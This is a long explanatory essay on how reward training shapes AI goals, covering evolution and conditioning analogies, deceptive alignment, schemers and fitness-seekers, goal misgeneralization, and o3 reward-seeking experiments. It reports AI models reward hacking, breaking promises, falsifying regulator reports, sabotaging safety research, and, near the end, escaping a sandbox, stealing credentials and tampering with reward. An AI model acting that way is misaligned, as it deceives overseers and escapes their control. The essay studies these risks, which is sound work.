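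In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so Rad and colleagues conclude that reward training can't create a type of answer that the model never gives. Soubki and colleagues' simulations have the same limit for traits. But a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so no answer starts at exactly zero. The practical limit is that a rare answer may never be sampled. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion and each batch contains 2,048 answers, it would appear on average once in about 490,000 batches.

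*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares twenty pairs of released models, each with a base model and a version trained with rewards. The paper divides the improvement into three parts. Finishing means completing an answer within the length limit, reliability means more often solving problems that the base model sometimes solved, and reach means solving problems on which the base model scored zero. Reach rarely contributed much. Finishing usually contributed the most. Even when the researchers counted the overlap between finishing and reliability as reliability, finishing made up less than half of the gain in only three comparisons.

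One comparison used only problems on which the reward-trained model finished more often and scored higher than the base model. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the reward-trained model scored 0.68 and the base model scored 0.44. With about 64,000 tokens, the base model scored 0.80. So the base model could already solve many of these problems, and reward training mainly taught it to solve them with fewer tokens.

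Reinforcement learning may appear to give a model a new ability when it has only made a rare success common. The researchers sampled eight answers per problem, and a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time before training has about a 66 per cent chance of failing all eight times.

These results favour selection, but they don't show that reward training can't build new behaviour. Training can make an answer more probable even if that answer never appears in it, because its probability depends on the same parameters as the answers that do appear. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution has a probability of one in ten billion, so the model will practically never produce it. If reward training on single-step problems raises the success rate to 90 per cent per step, and the skill carries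 over to longer problems, the probability of the whole solution rises to about 35 per cent, even though no complete solution was sampled or rewarded in training.

Reinforcement learning seems to both select existing behaviour and build new behaviour. Natural selection similarly builds complicated organs by favouring simpler versions that are already useful. The main question is then whether the intermediate steps towards a new behaviour earn a reward. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, a model that knew only forward reasoning had no obvious series of useful steps leading to backward reasoning. Learning to handle longer problems, however, could build on success with shorter ones.

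The Price equation can't show whether something new has appeared. When the ten-step solution rises from one in ten billion to 35 per cent, the whole change counts as selection under the equation, because the text of the solution has stayed the same. A rise from 20 to 35 per cent would also count entirely as selection.

An informal experiment provides some evidence of apparently new behaviour. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using its own ratings of its answers as the reward. Most of the prompts were about the model itself. Before training, it always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, and always denied having feelings. After training, some versions called themselves Llama-3 or the Guardian Angel of China, and many claimed to have feelings or be conscious. Part of this change came from a habit of answering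 "yes" to any question, so Zhong also analysed the results without the models that did this excessively.

All 60 runs ended with somewhat different personas, although they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Each of two versions of the rating request was used in 30 runs, so the differences within each set must have come largely from which answers the model happened to sample. This looks more like drift than a steady push towards the best answer. But the model also supplied the rewards, so a small early change could alter what it rewarded later, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly a fixed reward would shape the result.

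It is also unclear whether the new personas were absent at the start or only rare. A limited set of questions would miss an answer that the untrained model gives once in 10,000 attempts. One could check by calculating the probability that the untrained model assigns to statements from the trained models, as Soubki and colleagues did for successive versions of a model. A probability of one in 10,000 would suggest that training amplified a rare answer. If it were one in ten billion, the answer could hardly have become common through its own rewards alone, so we would have to look for the intermediate answers that led to it.

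## What each comparison predicts about the goals an AI will learn

Two models can give the same answers throughout training for different reasons, and the difference may show only in a situation that training didn't include. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people build a system to do from what the system itself pursues. People design bottle caps to keep water in bottles, for example, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. The paper uses "optimiser" only for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A trained network may not be an optimiser in this sense, but if it is, its objective may differ from the loss or reward its developers used.

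For example, suppose we train an agent with reinforcement learning to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as an agent that heads for red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the two agents would go different ways. This is the problem of Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's frog again, since the rewards alone don't determine which agent training will produce. We need a further theory of training to predict that.

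### The argument from evolution

The best-known forecast, based on human evolution, is that AIs will probably come to want things that accompanied success in training, rather than success itself or what their developers intended. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on the most copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. Yet people mostly want other things, such as good food, friendship and status, and many use contraception. Proponents of the forecast argue that training resembles natural selection because it keeps adjusting a system for its performance without specifying how the system should work inside.

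Hubinger and colleagues used evolution only to illustrate their terms. In a footnote, they wrote that they didn't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, but offered it as evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof. Humans show that selection can produce agents whose goals differ from what was selected for, but we can't tell from one case how often this will happen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the comparison more weight in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, uses squirrels to explain the mismatch. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they had brains that could plan to store food, last the winter and breed in spring, and an instinct to hide nuts was much easier for selection to produce. Similarly,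 genes that made sugar taste pleasant to humans were simpler than genes for a concept of nutrition, and among our ancestors the two had much the same effect.

Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what helped them became a large one once people could make Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in the same way. As an early sign, Yudkowsky and Soares point to models that flatter even users at risk of psychosis. They also note that training data often fit "do what helps" and "do what makes people say you helped" equally well.

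That last point is the same as in the red door example and doesn't depend on evolution. The squirrel example adds the claim that, of two equally successful goals, the crude one that is available early will win. But the ancestors of squirrels evolved an instinct because they had no concept of winter, whereas a language model has learned about winter, nutrition and helpfulness from text before its reward training begins. The explanation therefore suits a network that starts reward training with random parameters better than a pretrained one.

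The evidence from people is also less clear than it looks. One AI safety researcher thinks humans do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. If so, humans may partly be an example of unfinished selection. A defender of the comparison could answer that developers also stop training before it has removed every mismatch.

### Whether evolution shaped our goals directly

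Pope's account of evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) bears on goals, although he was mainly disputing a forecast that AI capabilities will suddenly shoot up as humanity's did. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* quotes him as saying that the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Differences in reproduction only slightly change the balance of traits in the species. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that produces the behavior, and those adjustments are kept.

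On this account, evolution gave people taste buds and a way of learning, not a desire for ice cream, which children come to like by eating it. A contributor to an AI safety forum concludes that evolution sets up minds rather than growing them, and that misalignment looks much less likely once we compare training with how a child learns. This is close to Byrnes's mapping. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) uses a similar one, in which evolution corresponds to a company's trials of different models and training methods.

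*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding the mechanism in one case doesn't make evolution worthless as evidence about other cases. Otherwise, we would have to throw out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection is fair, but a case gives weaker evidence the more its mechanism differs from that of the case we want to predict. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences don't affect the lesson. Fitness isn't one of our motives, and even parental love is now less closely linked to fitness than it was among our ancestors.

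Another reply accepts that training corresponds to a person's learning within a lifetime but still reaches a pessimistic conclusion. It compares the AI's programmers to an imaginary designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and a sensible set of rewards, including pain for injuries, pleasure for sugar and satisfaction for exploring. Today she would find people drinking cola, exploring video games from the sofa and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

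This version of the argument is stronger than the one about squirrels, because it doesn't require training to resemble evolution. But the designer left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can change the rewards whenever they see a result they don't like.

### Breeders instead of birds

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* builds on this difference. Developers choose the training text, the scorers and the tasks, much as people chose which wolves and dogs would breed. Dogs evolved lower levels of a stress hormone than wolves, and they respond warmly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do are mostly breeds people bred for aggression.

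According to the post, the example of dogs doesn't guarantee that AI will be safe for humans. A superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humanity with more attentive owners, and breeders can select only for traits they notice. The post attributes models' flattery to their training objectives, which reward them for being enjoyable to talk to.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think controlling the feedback lets developers control an AI's goals. Developers score behaviour without knowing what structures in the network produce it, so Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to natural selection rather than to engineers. They are partly right. A breeder who wants dogs that love people will choose the same puppies as a breeder who wants dogs that only act that way, unless one of them finds a test that distinguishes the two kinds of dog. But developers, unlike natural selection, can look for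 such a test.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead stress how much information each process can store. The results of natural selection had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. They think this makes kindness *less* likely in AIs, because in a small genome it was simpler to encode an animal that really was a good friend than one that knew when it could safely pretend. Gradient descent can instill huge numbers of patterns of friendly conversation, so it has less need to produce actual kindness.

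This may be true, but it weakens their example of sugar. Nutrition was hard to encode in genes because a concept takes up so much room, and a method with more room might also encode the goal that developers intended. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that a current language model can define genetic fitness very well, though no genome contains that concept, but adds that a model can understand a goal without adopting it. The extra capacity therefore makes evolution a poorer guide to both outcomes.

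Dan Hendrycks makes a separate evolutionary argument, about competition between whole AI systems. He argues that natural selection among AIs will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Unlike the argument from squirrels, this one predicts what the goals will be. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks using Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be Darwinian to different degrees, and their summary of the paper emphasises differences from biological evolution.

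If developers abandon models that resist being switched off, they select against self-preservation, at least where the resistance is visible. If customers or armed forces prefer systems that are hard to switch off, they select for it. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends more on who chooses among the systems than on the existence of a population.

### Whether the comparison predicts anything else

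A critic on the AI safety forum asked whether the comparison with evolution predicts anything about training apart from disaster. It doesn't explain, for example, why the optimiser AdamW behaves differently from Adam, or what kinds of solution a network will tend to learn. The critic thought the comparison with the brain had a better record, since the brain inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a learner trains again on stored experiences.

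Another contributor replied that networks can fit their training data too closely, as species can fit one habitat too closely. The contributor also noted that networks lose old skills when they train on a new task, much as species lose organs they no longer use, and that learning rates and mutation rates both work best at intermediate values. The critic answered that people had found these parallels after the facts were known, and that engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which has no obvious counterpart in evolution. The other contributor suggested that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, but this was also an explanation after the fact.

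The critic is mostly right. Ku, Griffiths and Chan derived a correct prediction from evolutionary biology, but it concerned where a system stores what it learns, so its success gives little support to a forecast about the goals a system will learn.

### Two opposite predictions from conditioning

Conditioning is a closer match to reward training, but people have drawn opposite predictions from it. "Reward is not the optimization target," a 2022 essay about policy gradient methods, states one of them in its title. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act.

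Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and grasp it, and none of these has to represent reward. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could seize the button, but nothing in its training has made it want the stronger button-pressing habit that would result. Similarly, people who know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding don't usually seek it out. In the essay, an agent counts as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

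The essay's author also argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue it, so selecting for reward need not produce AIs that pursue reward. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact to argue that AIs won't want what their developers want. The two conclusions are compatible, and both count against expecting AIs to seek reward by default.

Kokotajlo gives the main argument for the opposite forecast. An AI that aims at anything other than being reinforced will sometimes score lower in training than an AI that aims at being reinforced. Training will then change the first AI until it also aims at being reinforced.

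The argument depends on mistakes in the scoring. Suppose 5 of 100 programming tasks have faulty tests that only a wrong program can pass. An AI that tries to write correct programs passes 95 tasks, for an average reward of 0.95, and an AI that tries to pass the tests passes all 100, for an average reward of 1. In an idealised replicator process where a motive's fitness is *e* raised to its average reward, the share of AIs trying to pass the tests grows by about 5 per cent a round relative to the share trying to write correct programs. After 100 rounds, the ratio of the first share to the second is about 148 times what it was at the start. If all the tests were accurate, the ratio would not change.

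Reward-seeking also has to exist before reward can strengthen it. The 2022 essay argued that, early in training, an agent was no more likely to think about reward than to put rubbish away in order to see a blue wall. In 2025 its author conceded that this reasoning doesn't apply to language models, which have read about reward in pretraining, and judged reward-seeking more likely than before. But the author still expects that ordinary reward training won't produce a reward optimiser on its own. A model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test may want to pass the test without caring about the reward that the training program then computes.

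Kokotajlo lists further reasons for doubt. Conflicts between the task and the score may be too rare to matter in a limited number of training steps. Also, most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, except perhaps drug addicts.

In both forecasts, reward strengthens whatever leads to high scores. They differ on what the learner was thinking when it scored well, which conditioning theory can't determine. Reynolds's two pigeons likewise learned different things from the same rewards. What a language model is thinking when it scores well will depend on the ideas it brings from pretraining and how often its scorer makes mistakes that the model can detect.

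### Selection of whole policies or of their parts

The prediction also changes if the learner understands how training affects it. Suppose an agent values raspberries but can earn a large reward by collecting blueberries. Its policy is its whole way of choosing actions, including its liking for raspberries.

If training keeps or discards whole policies, as natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, the agent should collect the blueberries. A high score preserves the whole policy, including the liking for raspberries. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of strategy deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its training objective only as a means to a different goal.

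If training strengthens or weakens parts of a policy, collecting blueberries may strengthen the agent's desire for them until it no longer cares about raspberries. An agent that still cares about raspberries should therefore give up the reward for collecting blueberries, as someone might refuse an addictive drug for fear that it would harm their other interests.

Policy gradient training acts on the model's parts, but this doesn't determine what the model should do. If the model writes that it will collect the blueberries in order to stay fond of raspberries, the update strengthens this reasoning along with the choice, because GRPO credits every token equally. The liking for raspberries may then survive. If the model instead collects the blueberries without thinking about raspberries, the update probably strengthens a simpler attraction to blueberries.

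Developers do select whole policies outside the training run, when they release one version of a model and discard another. A model that understood both training and this selection might have reason to behave differently in each. It could not use either strategy in pretraining, because the text is fixed.

### Goals without a biological default

If gradient descent is neither Darwinian selection nor Skinnerian reinforcement, we have no default prediction from biology about the goals a model will learn. Those goals will follow from its data, its architecture and the path that training took.

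An AI may learn goals directly from its training data. Pretraining text contains many characters with goals, and Kokotajlo suggests that a future AI might take its goals from science-fiction stereotypes about AI, if later reward training doesn't override them.

A model's architecture limits the kind of thinking that can produce its actions. Evolution can favour a small mutation even if the resulting brain needs millions of sequential steps to reach a decision. The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of about four sequential operations each, so it takes about 500 steps to produce a token. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the "wild guess" that Llama is largely a huge collection of shallow patterns. A model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps, so the limit matters less for recent models.

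Knowing that a goal would earn a high reward is not enough to predict that training will reach it. Gradient descent changes the network that already exists, so the path to the goal matters too. One forum contributor pointed out that wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring, but no series of mutations leads there. By contrast, a model that already avoids wolves might learn to avoid bears with a small update, because it can reuse what it has learned.

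This view has the fewest mistaken assumptions, but it also yields the fewest predictions. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, who had considered the same evidence in the same project, each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI that could do a research engineer's work. Their estimates for reward or reinforcement were 50, 5 and 20 per cent, a tenfold difference between the highest and lowest. For proxies, which are goals that were only correlated with reward in training, they were 50, 80 and 50 per cent.

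### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to put these forecasts into one framework. They begin with "cognitive patterns", computations in a model that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the probabilities of the model's actions in many contexts. They use "selection" to mean that a pattern gains influence.

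Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to some result. The term describes behaviour, without assuming that a network has separate parts for beliefs and desires. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts as a motivation.

Their main tool is a graph of causes and effects. For a model that learns programming by reinforcement learning, a simplified version runs:

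actions → tests passed and score from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Reward leads to influence because the update strengthens the patterns that produced rewarded actions. We estimate how fit a motivation is by placing its goal on the graph and asking how much pursuing that goal would increase the motivation's influence.

A goal can be fit even if achieving it has no direct effect on training. Suppose a model's goal is a high reward figure in a log file that the training program never reads. The goal gains influence if passing tests is the best way to raise the figure, but it gains none if the model edits the file instead. Its fitness therefore depends on what the model can do.

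Three kinds of motivation can reach the maximum fitness in the simplified graph:

| Kind | What it seeks | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or a close cause of it such as reward | Probably keeps doing whatever would be selected for |
| Schemer | A consequence of having influence, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power |
| Optimal kludge | A mixture of narrower aims that together earn the maximum reward | Depends on the mixture |

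In the example with five faulty tests, a competent enough model with any of these three motivations would pass all 100 tests. A model that only wanted to write correct programs, as its developers intended, would pass 95. The intended motivation is therefore not the fittest, and behaviour in training doesn't distinguish the other three.

### Priors and the choices of developers

Mallen and Shlegeris use priors to choose between equally fit motivations. These priors cover everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. They compare this to Bayesian updating. Suppose that before reward training we give the intended motivation a probability of 60 per cent, a kludge 30 per cent and reward-seeking 10 per cent, and that selection favours the last two by a factor of three. The new probabilities are about 33, 50 and 17 per cent. The kludge is still three times as likely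 as reward-seeking, because selection favoured both equally.

Pretraining is an important source of priors. Many models probably finish reward training without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Simplicity may favour a single general motivation over many narrow ones, while speed may favour narrow habits that need less reasoning. There are also far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than ways of seeking fitness, and some people take this as evidence that scheming is likely. A commenter on the post objected that we can't conclude anything from such counts unless we know which goals networks tend to learn. This seems right, since the number of possible goals is irrelevant if training almost never produces most of them.

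Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and decide whether to release it. For example, they might credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its goal, while a model that wanted influence after deployment would refuse. Such tests can remove reward-seekers, but they may also favour schemers that are good enough at hiding their goals.

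The framework works less well if chance events early in training have lasting effects. For example, a model penalised a few times for an obvious trick may never try a subtle version that would have earned more reward, and a graph of a single training episode doesn't capture this history.

A larger omission is reflection. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, expects it to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Such an AI might examine and revise its own aims, as a person may after reading philosophy. A later clarification of the model acknowledges that reflection might even be the dominant influence. If it is, knowing which motivations training favoured would tell us only what motivations the AI had when it began to reflect.

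### Whether the model needs an analogy

Mallen and Shlegeris borrow the words "selection" and "fitness" from biology, but their reasoning doesn't depend on models resembling organisms. It requires only a causal link between a model's behaviour and which of its computations gain influence. For policy gradients, the update rule provides that link. Their account is closer to conditioning, because it requires the consequences of behaviour to affect what the model learns. For that reason, it treats pretraining only as a source of priors.

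The framework also recovers what was most useful in the older arguments. Its principle that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for" leads to the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares drew from squirrels, but doesn't depend on that analogy. Unlike the analogy, it also includes reward-seeking among the likely outcomes. The two forecasts from conditioning become different positions on the same graph. One robot wants tidy rooms, which come one step before reward, and the other wants reward itself.

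An analogy could still help set the priors, which the graph doesn't specify. The evolution of squirrels suggests giving more weight to crude drives that appear early, and human learning suggests a mixture of values in which reward plays a small part. But these comparisons are least reliable about a pretrained model's starting point, because squirrels and children don't start out with a large amount of text about goals, rewards and AI.

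## Experiments on what trained models pursue

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early experiment on learned goals, which used PPO to train networks to play simple video games. The networks had no pretraining, so they had not been trained on any text about goals or rewards. More recent experiments use language models, which begin reward training with a great deal of knowledge about how AI systems are scored.

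### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, which is 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

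An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the number it collects is weak evidence about its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava might explain the difference. Trinh and Nguyen found evidence in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This makes sense, because an agent that already ran right would not have earned any more reward by detecting the coin.

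PPO's critic, the network that predicts rewards, learned to value the end wall, while the network that chooses actions learned from the same rewards to go right. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

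Langosco and colleagues compare such results to the mismatch between human desires and genetic fitness. Another of their agents fits this comparison well. During training, it earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. But we would also expect conditioning to make a learner pursue whatever had accompanied reward, so the result doesn't favour either the Darwinian or the Skinnerian comparison.

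Neither comparison predicts which substitute a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Reynolds's two pigeons responded to different features when he separated colour from shape, but these agents behaved consistently across repeated training runs. Their preference for colour therefore probably came from something the runs shared, such as the network's architecture.

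More varied training made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, even when only 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A breeder who knows about an ambiguity can remove it this way on purpose, which natural selection can't do. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the area containing the cheese was quite large. A crude goal can therefore outlast the conditions that made it accurate, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

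### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

A language model that pursues high scores from its grading program behaves just like one that pursues its users' approval, as long as the same answers earn both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. They studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

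The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint to predict invented articles, memos and other documents that treated the grader's preferences as fact. They did this rather than state the preferences in a prompt because a model might treat the statement as false or as part of a test. Each belief had about 4,600 documents, which described what the grader or another authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it. This training used the same kind of loss as pretraining. It supplied a belief, and how the model responded to that belief depended on its earlier training.

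Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader wanted double quotation marks in programs and users wanted single ones, and taught another copy the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use double marks more often than the second. They taught both preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

They did this for three harmless choices of programming style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This took 36 copies of each checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader over each of the other authorities. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others. The trend toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some of the longer ones.

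The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
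|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty made a larger difference than the other belief.

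To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to please a known authority. It usually identified that authority, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second.

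This is good evidence that reward training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. But the upward trend comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. OpenAI also trained o3 further between these checkpoints and its release. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that the rate of misconduct in the test with falsified reports fell from 95.2 per cent at the late checkpoint to 0.7 per cent in the released model. Written reasoning about oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model's reasons had improved or whether it had the same reasons and no longer wrote them down.

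### What the o3 results mean for conditioning

The new information about the grader in the documents changed the late checkpoint's behaviour even though no response was rewarded. It should not have mattered much if reward had only strengthened a habit of breaking promises. The model's behaviour looks less like that of Thorndike's cats than that of Tolman's rats, which used what they had learned about a maze once they discovered food in it.

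A defender of the conditioning view can reply that reward strengthened the computation that works out what the grader will score highly. That reply fits the account of reinforcement in "Reward is not the optimization target", but it doesn't fit the essay's original forecast, which its author has since revised for language models.

The results don't establish that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval in itself or seeks it to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

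The same o3 run bears on Kokotajlo's argument that scoring mistakes will favour AIs that aim at reward. OpenAI found that the model increasingly reasoned about how it was being graded. On safety tests, it mentioned that it might be in such a test in 20.6 per cent of answers, up from 2 per cent. Yet OpenAI observed very little successful cheating in the training environments over this period. Unless its monitors missed a lot, something other than faulty scoring probably helped make reasoning about the grader useful. For example, a programmer who thinks about what the tests will check may write a better program without cheating.

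### A toy model of variety and reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* explores how this kind of usefulness could make reward-seeking spread. Apollo's Trait Selection Decomposition likewise predicts that varied training favours general strategies. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's answers to each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local habits. If *p* is the share of reward-seeking answers, then:

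expected reward = *p* × reward-seeking skill + (1 − *p*) × local skill

Suppose reward-seeking answers earn an average reward of 0.8, other answers earn 0.3, and the model gives a reward-seeking answer with probability *p* = 0.01. The expected reward is 0.305. Training can raise it by making reward-seeking more common or by making the model better at either kind of answer. The model improves faster at the kind of answer it gives more often, so a rare strategy improves slowly. What the model learns in one environment can also carry over to others.

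A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts with an advantage of 0.5, which falls steadily to zero over 100 steps as local habits improve. Each environment raises *p* by an ordinary policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, and each increase carries over fully to all the other environments. If reward-seeking starts in 1 per cent of answers, about 40 environments are needed to raise it to half of answers before its advantage disappears. If it starts in 0.1 per cent, about 400 are needed. Because a starting share ten times smaller requires about ten times as many environments, the boundary is roughly a straight line when we plot both quantities on logarithmic scales.

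The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that local habits don't carry over between environments. If they carried over fully, as reward-seeking does, 40 environments would improve them 40 times as fast. Reward-seeking would also grow 40 times as fast but have only a fortieth of the time, so variety would make no difference. The result also depends on reward-seeking having an advantage at the start or improving quickly enough to gain one.

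Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for such an advantage. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represents its grader, and that suppressing this representation during training lowered the model's reward. It is less certain whether reasoning about reward carries over better than other skills. As a commenter on the post pointed out, arithmetic probably carries over well too. Nothing in the equations is specific to reward, so they describe how any general strategy could win, including a sincere attempt to work out what users want.

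*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that the local habits that improve a model's performance on a task don't help it when it reasons about reward. In a more realistic version, reward-seeking would benefit from those habits and would win more easily. The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also thought the toy model should include a penalty for learning each skill. The o3 trend fits the toy model but doesn't test it, because the researchers compared different points in one run and didn't vary the number of environments.

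### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) investigated its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises the experiment. The models first learned about reward hacks from text and were then trained with reinforcement learning in environments where the hacks would work. They reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

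The spread depended on how the training presented the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model that the exploit is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when models began to hack, but that models trained with inoculation prompts scored very close to those that had never learned to hack.

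A policy gradient makes an answer more probable *given its prompt*, and different parts of a network may produce the same answer to different prompts. This may explain why the framing mattered even though the models earned rewards for the same kind of cheating either way. If reward simply strengthened the act it followed, the framing should have made no difference.

For example, suppose a model converts a score for cheating into a probability, so that −4 means about 2 per cent and 4 means about 98 per cent. Part of the score is a general willingness to break rules, which starts at −4. This willingness also affects sabotage. Without an inoculation prompt, training has to raise it by 8, to 4, to make cheating almost certain. With the prompt, the model's habit of following instructions might already add 4 to the score. Training needs to add only another 4, which it divides equally between the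 general willingness to break rules and obedience to the prompt. The general willingness ends at −2. If we remove the prompt, the model cheats about 12 per cent of the time instead of 98.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly explains inoculation as a change in which prompts the model associates with the behaviour. This is a form of stimulus control, so the misconduct may return when something resembles the training prompt. Højmark and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who warn that common remedies can hide misalignment behind such triggers.

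Another possible explanation is that inoculation works by convincing the model that cheating is compatible with being good. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training models on documents that presented the belief as true. The models then expressed it much more often, even under hostile questioning, and described their own cheating more favourably. But this did not inoculate them. Inoculation seems to depend on what influences the model while it cheats, not just on what it will say about cheating when asked. The models may also have failed to recall the belief during the programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that models often recalled their implanted beliefs poorly in some environments.

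We can't use the spread as evidence for conditioning, because it also occurs without reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, and its scores on tests unrelated to medicine fell sharply, by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and 0.46 on a set of questions about alignment. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from text it is given, so nothing it did had been rewarded or punished. A better explanation is that pretraining had already linked different kinds of misconduct inside the model.

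*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a large model that learned to cheat. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately gave it extensive reinforcement learning in many of the company's real training environments that were vulnerable to reward hacks. Anthropic considered the result a plausible proxy for what might happen if it had not worked to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model escaped from its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other computer systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave dangerous advice about weapons when asked.

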